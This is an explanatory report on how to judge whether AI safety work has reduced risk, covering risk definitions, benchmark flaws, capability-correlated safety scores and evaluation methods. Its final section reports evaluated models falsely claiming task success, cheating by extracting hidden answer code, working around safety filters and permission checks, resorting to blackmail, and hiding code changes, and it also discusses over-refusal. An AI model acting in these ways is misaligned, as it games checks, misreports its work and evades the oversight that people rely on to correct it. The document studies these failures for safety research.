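# Metrics for Assessing Whether AI Safety Work Has Reduced Risk

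## What does it mean for AI safety work to have reduced risk?

AI safety work is research, engineering, testing and policy meant to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of these harms, such as discrimination and fraud, already happen. Others have not happened, including AI-assisted biological attacks and the loss of human control over very capable systems. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues set much of the field's early technical agenda. Governments took up the subject in 2023, when Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and founded a national institute to study the risks. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the dangers of more capable models, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

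It is hard to establish whether AI safety work has made anyone safer. Some of the harms it aims to prevent may never happen even without the work, so a decade without them is weak evidence that it succeeded. A rise in accidents may mean only that more people use AI. Much of the difficulty, though, comes from the words "safety", "risk" and "reduced", each of which has several meanings that lead to different conclusions.

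### Which work, and which harms

Some safety work is theoretical, such as catalogues of possible harms or arguments about whether capable AI agents would tend to seek power. Other work studies existing models: evaluators test what a model can do, red teams pose as malicious users, and interpretability researchers examine the computations inside it. Developers also change the model or what surrounds it, for example by filtering dangerous material out of training data or screening the model's answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, also includes "societal resilience". Measures of this kind, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or patching software faster, can reduce risk without making any model safer because they protect the potential targets.

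People in the field disagree about which harms AI safety covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define it broadly as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, from biased hiring to pandemics. They contrast this with a "Catastrophic Conception", on which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. They find this narrower view in the work of prominent researchers, including a 2024 paper that describes the AI safety problem as the claim that advanced systems "may threaten the survival of the human species" or permanently disempower it. Some other writers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes theoretical work and many governance proposals. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm and assigns deliberate attacks to security.

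Harding and Kirk-Giannini have two main arguments for the broad definition. One is that the same research often bears on both present and catastrophic harms. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text its developers trained it on. The other is that a field that wants to reduce harm should rank projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and a definition that excludes present harms rules out some projects before anyone has compared them. They add that researchers can assess work on existing systems far more easily than work on systems nobody has built. Under the catastrophic definition, a result about today's models counts only if one also assumes that it will carry over to future models. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, also favours a broad field, partly because tying safety to existential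 risk (human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects) may turn people who doubt such predictions against safety measures in general.

One worry is that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would keep its priority if it deserved to on merit, although they suspect it would not. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on comparing the merit of preventing a harm that officials can count with that of preventing one that has never occurred. Nobody can currently make that comparison well, and a field that rewards demonstrable results could come to favour whatever is easiest to count.

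Official bodies have mostly narrowed their scope. When the British institute opened, then-prime minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech but kept fraud and child sexual abuse imagery in the remit, so the institute's work still includes some present harms. Bengio and colleagues likewise dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition of their report had covered.

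The choice of definition can change whether safety work counts as successful. Casper and Mindermann cite an estimate that photorealistic AI videos appearing to depict child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. This is a large harm that safety work failed to stop under the broad definition, but it has no bearing on whether the work succeeded under the catastrophic definition.

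### Risk and the measures that stand in for it

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The European Union's AI Act defines it in almost the same words, and the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them and add up the results over every harmful event:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of an event E, and s(E) is how bad E would be. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that each part of this definition leaves room for choice.

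The size of a risk depends on whether the "event" is harm from a single conversation with an AI system or harm from any conversation during the year. The first is usually very unlikely, while the second can be close to certain. If each conversation has an independent chance p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, that chance is about 63% over a million conversations and above 99.99% over ten million. A company can therefore accurately describe the same product as very low-risk or as almost sure to hurt someone, depending on which event it chooses.

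Probability is even harder to estimate for something that has never happened. A frequentist, who estimates probabilities from observed frequencies, may put the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack at zero if the records contain none, while a Bayesian starts from a prior estimate and keeps the figure above zero. Gasiola and colleagues warn that the freedom to choose between these methods invites "risk hacking", in which a company could collect little data, observe no harm and report no risk.

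Multiplying severity by probability can also make an extremely severe but very unlikely harm look mild. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act in effect puts severity first and prohibits some uses without weighing how probable the harm is. Someone who reasons that way and someone who reasons from expected risk could reasonably disagree about how much the same safety improvement was worth.

Researchers cannot measure risk directly, so they rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what they care about. For example, the share of dangerous requests a model refuses is a proxy for protection against misuse. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks or questions used to score models) and found that many rest on a proxy of a proxy. Designers first turn an abstract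 idea of safety into a set of prompts, then turn the model's answers into a number. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law to Charles Goodhart's observation that regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. When developers tune a model to score highly on a safety test, the score comes to reflect the tuning more than the model's safety.

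Measures also differ in timing. A lagging indicator, such as the number of abusive videos in circulation, records harm that has already occurred. A leading indicator, such as the effort needed to break a model's safeguards, changes before the harm occurs. Another leading indicator is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has said in advance that stronger protections are needed. Leading indicators appeal to policymakers because of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

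Casper and Mindermann describe a Reddit forum about ChatGPT where posts about attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists covered the phenomenon. It is less clear that the rise preceded the harm, since some of the people posting may already have been suffering from it. A leading indicator is even harder to assess for a harm that has never occurred, because the indicator is a forecast and nobody has yet had the chance to check whether the harm follows.

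### From money to events

Safety work affects the world through several steps. Funders supply money and staff, and the staff produce papers and tools. Developers adopt some of those tools, which changes properties of their models, such as how often they give dangerous help. Real users and attackers then interact with the changed models, which may or may not lead to harmful events.

Measurement gets harder at each step from spending to events in the world. Budgets and salaries are easy to add up. Papers are easy to count, but the count doesn't show which ones were good. Measuring the properties of models requires tests, and the results can depend on how the tests are set up. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) notes that simple choices of experimental design can produce very different findings about an AI system's values. Tests also tend to reveal only a lower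 limit on how badly a model can behave, since testers may have missed worse behaviour. Events in the world are the most direct evidence and the hardest to interpret. Casper and Mindermann describe the downstream consequences of AI as "diffuse and systemic", and many things besides safety work affect them. The number of AI-assisted frauds, for example, also depends on banks, the police and how many criminals subscribe to AI tools.

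Safety work can also succeed at one step and fail at the next. Casper and Mindermann judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they blame weak incentives for developers to adopt those methods. Even when a developer does adopt a method, users may be able to remove the safeguards if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter its parameters. A long list of publications or a good test result at release is therefore weak evidence of less harm unless someone has also checked what happened at the later steps.

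### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that safety work has reduced risk may mean that total harm fell, that harm per use fell, or that harm is lower than it would have been without the work. All three meanings are reasonable, but risk can be lower in one sense and higher in another.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system handles 1 billion requests a year and fails harmfully once in a million. Its developer then improves it while its usage grows twentyfold.

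| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per year | 1 billion | 20 billion |
| Harmful failures per request | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Harmful failures per year | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The developer can truthfully report a tenfold improvement while a public health official can truthfully report that the number of victims has doubled. The developer's figure is useful for deciding whether to use the system, and the official's for deciding how many hospital beds to provide.

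Estimates for real models also show that two models with the same failure rate can differ in potential harm. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In scenarios involving suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential burden of harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times that from the Anthropic model, mostly because they assigned it 59% of the relevant use, compared with 3%. These are rough estimates of exposure based on assumptions about who uses which model and how often, not counts of teenagers who were harmed.

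Judging what the safety work achieved requires a counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what would have happened without it. Neither the failure rate nor the total number of failures provides this. In the invented example, 20 billion requests at the old failure rate would have produced 20,000 failures, so the improvement seems to have prevented 18,000. This calculation assumes that the safety work caused the improvement and that use would have grown just as fast without it. The second assumption may well be wrong. Casper and Mindermann describe concerns about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, which suggests that safer systems attract more use. If use had stayed at 1 billion requests without the work, failures would have stayed at 1,000, and the work would have added 1,000 failures, along with any benefits from the extra 19 billion requests.

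The counterfactual is even harder to observe for a catastrophe. In a second invented example, the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming decade rises from 10% to 12% as models become more capable, but would have risen to 15% without safety work. The work reduced risk by three percentage points relative to the counterfactual, even though risk rose by two. Counting events could not confirm this. A decade without a catastrophe has an 88% probability with the work and an 85% probability without it, so such a decade would be almost no evidence of whether the work reduced risk.

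Any claim that safety work has reduced risk needs a stated baseline, because baselines differ in ways that are easy to miss. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a "business as usual" scenario in which governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Its results can help show where further work is needed, but they can't be used to measure what past work accomplished, because the baseline already includes the effects of that work. Bengio and colleagues define "marginal risk" as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Researchers look for evidence of marginal risk in uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with an AI model and without it, for example with only the internet. Both marginal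 risk and uplift compare outcomes with and without the model, whereas measuring the effect of safety work requires comparing the same model with and without its safeguards.

Researchers can sometimes come close to seeing what would have happened without one particular safeguard, by testing a version of the model that its developer never trained to refuse. They can't observe a world without a whole field's work over ten years, so they have to estimate its effect from much weaker comparisons.

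## Does a better score on a safety benchmark mean less risk?

Most public comparisons of AI models' safety rely on benchmarks. A typical safety benchmark consists of a few hundred prompts, many of them requests for something harmful. Testers give the model each prompt, and a person or a second AI model judges the answers. The score is the share of answers judged safe. "Safe" has usually meant that the model refused, although *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a move towards counting helpfulness as well.

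*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on the leading models by March 2024. With so many to choose from, a company can report just the tests on which it does well.

A new model that beats an old one on a safety benchmark is usually also better at mathematics, coding and reading. If careful reading helps on the benchmark, the score would have gone up even without any safety work, so a higher score alone doesn't show that safety work succeeded.

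### Scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They started with a table in which each row was one of 26 chat models and each column was one of 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no test dominated merely because its scores were more spread out. Then they reduced each row to a single number:

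capability score of model i = Σ wⱼ × zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled result on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the weight on that benchmark. Principal component analysis picks the weights that spread the models' scores as far apart as possible, with the squared weights summing to 1. This weighted sum, the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation in the table, so a model that did well on one capability test usually did well on the others. Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

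Finally, Ren and colleagues flipped the scale of each safety benchmark where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' results and their capability scores. This correlation compares only how the two measures rank the models. A coefficient of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that they are exactly reversed. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low.

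| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
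| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite prompts designed to defeat refusal | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving decently in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. They tentatively suggest a distinction between knowledge and conduct. More capable models were better at recognising that something is wrong, but they behaved somewhat worse in MACHIAVELLI's games. WMDP's correlation with capability is almost bound to be negative, because the benchmark counts correct answers about dangerous subjects against the model.

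A benchmark's name or stated purpose did not reliably show which group it belonged to. ANLI, an older language test built from examples that earlier models got wrong, and the jailbreak tests are all meant to measure robustness against adversaries, yet ANLI scores had a 0.82 correlation with capability. One version of BBQ, a test of social bias, supplies the answer in the text. Its designers included this version as a comparison. It mostly tests reading, and its scores had a 0.77 correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported it as a safety result.

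Their clearest example is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their scores differ only in the second term, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the stronger one. Lower scores are better, so the stronger model's score is about five times better. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at about 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20.

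These results cover chat models from 2024 or earlier, and the coefficients are rough. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.33 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, and several of the models come from the same families. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good. Random scores would have a correlation near zero too.

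### A gain from capability is still a gain

For a particular harm, it doesn't seem to matter where a safety improvement comes from. If a more capable model stops repeating a medical myth, its users are better off whether or not a safety team had anything to do with it. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents.

An increase in capability that raises a model's TruthfulQA score can also make deliberate misuse more dangerous. Models that did better on TruthfulQA tended to answer questions about biological weapons more accurately too. A higher TruthfulQA score is therefore reasonable evidence that a new model gives fewer false answers, but not that it is less dangerous overall.

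A better score also doesn't show that safety work caused the improvement. TruthfulQA scores correlated at 0.83 with the amount of computing power used in training. If scores rise whenever developers train bigger models, they would probably have risen without the safety work too, so the rise is very weak evidence that the work achieved anything.

But a correlation across models can't settle this on its own. Companies that can afford the largest models may also spend the most on safety training, in which case even a perfect measure of safety work would correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as chat assistants. Among these models, TruthfulQA scores still had a 0.70 correlation with capability, so later safety training can't explain most of the relationship.

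Testing the same model with and without a safety method prevents differences in capability between models from skewing the result. A gain on TruthfulQA in such a test is evidence for the method, even if the benchmark closely tracks capability across models. Ren and colleagues accept this reasoning but doubt that researchers will apply it consistently. They point to research on corrupted images, where early work used measures that controlled for capability and later work moved away from them.

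They conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that won't go away as models get larger. That is sensible advice for allocating research effort, but a problem that will be gone in the next model can still hurt people who use the current one.

The study establishes something narrower than its title suggests. For about half of the benchmarks it examined, a better score in a newer model is roughly what greater capability would predict, so anyone who cites such a score as an achievement of safety work needs further evidence.

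### What newer models show

Two later studies examined a similar question in newer models, mostly by testing how the models behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how readily AI agents choose harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in the study and among the most prone to unsafe choices. Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly capable but much less prone to them.

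*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) came closer to repeating the original analysis. It measured capability with two knowledge tests, one of which was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ren and colleagues had examined GPQA as a safety benchmark because researchers used it to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do.

Among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, capability had almost no correlation with resisting jailbreaks (0.08), but more capable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional workplace scenarios (−0.44). When Wang and colleagues added newer models, bringing the total to about 40, the correlations changed to 0.34 and −0.16. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

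Wang and colleagues also tested recognition with R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, the other knowledge test. The split between knowledge and conduct therefore seems to still exist in newer models, although Wang and colleagues did not rerun ETHICS or TruthfulQA.

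The jailbreak figures are harder to interpret. In 2024 the more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak, but in the largest recent group they were somewhat harder. One plausible explanation is that the companies with the best models have worked hard on resisting jailbreaks. If so, benchmark scores could rise with capability because safety work succeeded, and the method Ren and colleagues used could not distinguish this from a benchmark that only measures capability.

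Wang and colleagues found some evidence that developers' choices matter. After they adjusted for capability, the company behind a model accounted for about a third of the variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in jailbreak resistance. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, since each company contributed only a few models. Still, we would expect this pattern if some companies' safety work was more effective than others'.

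### Safety tests that disagree

Even tests that have little to do with capability may rank different models as safest. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on R-Judge and on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the highest safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89, but recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because a model gets credit whenever it fails to complete a harmful task, whether it refused or couldn't do it.

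R-Judge's official score, F1, is also flawed because a program can score well by calling every record unsafe. F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets F1 = 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this program would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

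Conclusions about how safety tests relate to each other can also depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Wang and colleagues found an apparent strong trade-off between AgentHarm and recognising harmless records with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02). When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, either positive or negative.

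Each test can still be useful, because the tests are designed to measure different things. AgentHarm scores agreed well with scores on a separate jailbreak test (0.72 after adjusting for capability), as expected, because both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. A developer who reports either score has evidence about that behaviour, but very little about the other things people mean by safety.

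### The harms that benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well anyone understood the risk beforehand. They found that 170 (81%) test only for known problems, using predetermined prompts such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of a familiar type of failure. Five test for problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers usually ignore, such as worse performance on unfamiliar data. Only two have a design that could reveal a kind of failure nobody had anticipated.

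Gaps in coverage matter more for safety than for capability. A mathematics test that omits geometry is still a useful test of algebra, but a model that passes every known safety test can still cause a disaster through a failure that nobody thought to test. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the benchmarks include a statement of which risks they leave out.

The scoring is also crude. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and just 14 of those give a principled justification for their scale. Under a plain pass or fail rate, a model that tells a cruel joke in five of 100 answers gets the same score as one that gives usable instructions for a poison in five of 100. Risk depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, and most of these scores leave out severity. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks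 by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

### From refusal rates to real exposure

A pass rate doesn't measure the probability of harm either, because it takes no account of how often people make the kind of request in question. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR-Bench 2024 benchmark, and the prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real interactions with chatbots. For self-harm, the model refused 97.8% of the test prompts, and the topic made up 0.05% of real queries. The formula gives 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or about 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million queries.

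Two of the paper's four printed results do not follow from the formula. For violence and extremism, the formula gives 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 0.0015, but the printed value is 0.0115. For sexual content, it gives 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 0.009, but the printed value is 0.0012. Swapping the two prevalence figures produces the printed values, so this looks like a simple slip. An appendix describes exposure to sexual content as much more frequent than exposure to violence, which agrees with the corrected values.

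| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused per million queries, recomputed | As printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 | 10 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 | 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 | 11,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 | 1,200 |

The refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%, but the estimated exposures differ by a factor of about 800. Raising the refusal rate by 1.2 percentage points would prevent about 710 responses per million queries in the sexual content category but only 6 in the self-harm category. On a benchmark that averages the categories, both improvements would raise the score by the same amount.

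The formula estimates how often bad answers occur but doesn't measure their severity, so a higher estimate for sexual content doesn't show that it is the greater risk. Much of that content may be fiction that adults asked for, while a single bad answer about self-harm could lead to a death. The formula also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts in the same category, which is doubtful if real requests are phrased differently or if the model can recognise a test. Prevalence can also change, because people who want to cause harm will look for the kinds of request that a model handles badly.

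In a second example, Yu and colleagues convert a benchmark result into an expected annual loss in dollars. They imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send 10 queries a day, or 3.65 million queries a year. If 1% of these are jailbreak attempts seeking copyrighted material and 0.6% of the attempts succeed, there are about 219 failures a year. They estimate a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit or payment, and a typical award of $31,591. The expected loss is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

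Only the 0.6% comes from a safety benchmark. The 1% is the share of jailbreak attempts of every kind, used in place of a figure that nobody has. The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is well below the ordinary average when a few awards run into the millions. These two errors push the estimate in opposite directions. The estimate is useful mainly because its assumptions are visible and other people can replace them.

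### An index that also scores harmless requests

Another weakness of refusal rates is that a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested whether models adapt their answers to the particular user and found a clear negative correlation between safety and helpfulness. Several of the safer models seemed to get their safety scores partly by being less helpful.

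The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026, is meant to correct for this. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives the first share more weight. Both kinds of request concern the same types of harm.

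The index has five components: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety, OR-Bench and the company's own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. *FORTRESS* (2025) tests national security and public safety risks with 500 adversarial prompts, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Experts wrote four to seven questions for judging the answers to each adversarial prompt. Scale Labs, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, publishes a risk score and an over-refusal score side by side.

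Combining a model's refusal rate on harmful requests and its answer rate on harmless ones into a single score makes models easier to rank but can hide differences in risk. Suppose the refusal rate counts for two thirds of the score and the answer rate for one third. A model that refuses every harmful request but answers only 70% of the harmless ones would score 90. A model that answers every harmless request but refuses only 85% of the harmful ones would also score 90. Someone worried about weapons should prefer the first model but couldn't identify it from the combined score alone.

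Artificial Analysis deliberately limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns. This version leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where much depends on context. The company lists deception and sycophancy for later versions. Its introduction to the index cites recent incidents in which models pursued their assigned goals with harmful side effects. But whether a model refuses harmful requests is weak evidence of what it will do while carrying out a legitimate one.

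The index covers 56 models, and the launch article plots their scores against the company's measure of intelligence. This is close to what Ren and colleagues recommended, because it lets readers see whether a high safety score is more than a by-product of capability.

Comparisons between the models need some care. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, including any filters the developers have added, but it runs open-weight models on its own machines without such filters. It does this to imitate a motivated attacker, who could download an open-weight model and run it unfiltered. The method makes sense for estimating misuse risk, but it means the index compares some companies' whole products with other companies' bare models.

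*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of the benchmark behind the Claude 3 Haiku figures, reports perfect scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In both cases the developer's moderation system had blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. This protects ordinary users as well as a refusal by the model would, but the scores are no evidence of how either model would behave if someone got past the filter. A fixed set of prompts also can't measure how much skill and time getting past the filter takes.

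### Tests that wear out

Four of the index's five components are public, so developers can train on them or on very similar prompts. Scale AI, which created FORTRESS, also trained NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models to be safer in four risk areas, including the kind of request that FORTRESS tests (*Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer*, 2026). The training may well have made the models safer, but a higher score is weaker evidence of that when the same company designs the test and supplies the training than when the trainers have never seen the test. The FORTRESS leaderboard includes some private prompts for this reason. Gray Swan, another testing company, keeps all of its benchmark items private, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

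Public tests also saturate, meaning that models score so high that the test can no longer measure improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the safety test WildGuardTest from another of its indexes in November 2026 for this reason. In a database of AI tests, the Stanford AIMS Lab's entries for *HarmBench* and for *XSTest*, which measures excessive refusal, list both tests as saturated.

Saturation doesn't necessarily mean the underlying problem has been solved. The HarmBench results in the Stanford database come from giving the model each harmful request directly. The original HarmBench uses 16 attack methods to try to get the model to comply, which makes it a much harder test. A model could refuse nearly every direct request and still comply when many of the attacks are used.

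Replacing a worn-out test makes it harder to tell whether AI has become safer over several years, because scores on the old and new tests aren't comparable. Testers can partly get around this by running the same models on both. *AIR-BENCH Live* did so with 14 models and found the new version harder by an average of 0.06 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers can use this average gap to roughly connect the two series of scores, but it is less reliable for any single model, particularly one whose developer trained it on the old questions.

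## Do models that behave well in tests behave well in use?

Refusal benchmarks are little help in predicting the behaviour of an agent, a model working on a legitimate task with access to files, email or a company's code. An agent might lie about whether it finished the job or get around a restriction that slows it down. Before releasing a model, developers try to estimate how often it will do such things. Most of their estimates come from staged situations, so they are only useful if the model behaves much the same way in real ones.

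### How developers measure misbehaviour

Researchers usually test a model's behaviour by writing a fictional scenario in which it could gain by misbehaving, running the model through it many times and reporting the share of runs in which it misbehaved. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), describes several such scenarios. In one, the model gets a software task that is impossible to complete, and the researchers check whether it falsely reports success. In another, it privately fills in a survey that will determine what powers it gets later, then has to give a copy to a safety board that rejects power-seeking answers. The researchers check whether it hands over an altered copy.

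Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use AI models to write them. With Petri, a tool Anthropic released in 2025, a person writes a short description of a situation. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. A second model reads the whole exchange and scores it for traits such as deception.

These audits often produce a score rather than a rate. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. An average of 1.4 could mean that the model misbehaved slightly in many conversations, or that it got the best possible score in 95.6% of them and the worst possible score in the other 4.4%, which would be far more dangerous.

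A model might cheat more or less often in a test if it were given different instructions. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR believes that the prompts used in the test can also influence the rate of cheating.

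Developers can also monitor real use, starting with use by their own staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, or fewer than 100 per million. This figure includes only the cases that the monitoring caught.

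### One developer's models during 2026

Anthropic publishes a system card (a long report on testing) with each major model, and sometimes a separate risk report. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* covers Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Mythos Preview. The system cards for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 compare each model with several earlier ones.

| Model | 2026 | Anthropic's finding on its behaviour |
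|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | No evidence of dangerous goals pursued consistently |
| Mythos Preview | April | Best-aligned model so far |
| Mythos 5 | June | Similar to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | July | Best so far on the automated audit, ahead of Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 |

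Behaviour seems to have improved over the year, but not with every release. It is harder to tell by how much, partly because the tests changed. In April Anthropic wrote that it had improved its alignment assessment since Opus 4.6, so the assessments of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview aren't strictly comparable. Comparisons between models in a single system card are more reliable, if Anthropic tested them all with the same version of the audit.

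The overall ranking also hides changes in opposite directions. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have completed a task. A company that uses the model to write software might reasonably consider it an improvement.

Models can also improve on a particular test without improving as much in general. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that leading models would resort to blackmail in a simulated workplace. Anthropic later reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. When the researchers tried a wider range of simulated settings, they found agents altering records and hiding a code change. The progress on the original tests was real, but it was weak evidence of how models would behave in untested situations.

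Better behaviour doesn't necessarily mean less risk either. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model and also judged its overall risk to be higher than that of previous models, though still very low. The two judgements are compatible because a model has to both attempt something harmful and succeed:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

Misbehaviour rates only help to estimate how often a model will attempt something harmful, but the probability of harm also depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. Mythos Preview was better at getting around restrictions than earlier models, and people used it with less supervision. If a new model makes half as many attempts but is three times as likely to succeed, the probability of harm rises by 50%.

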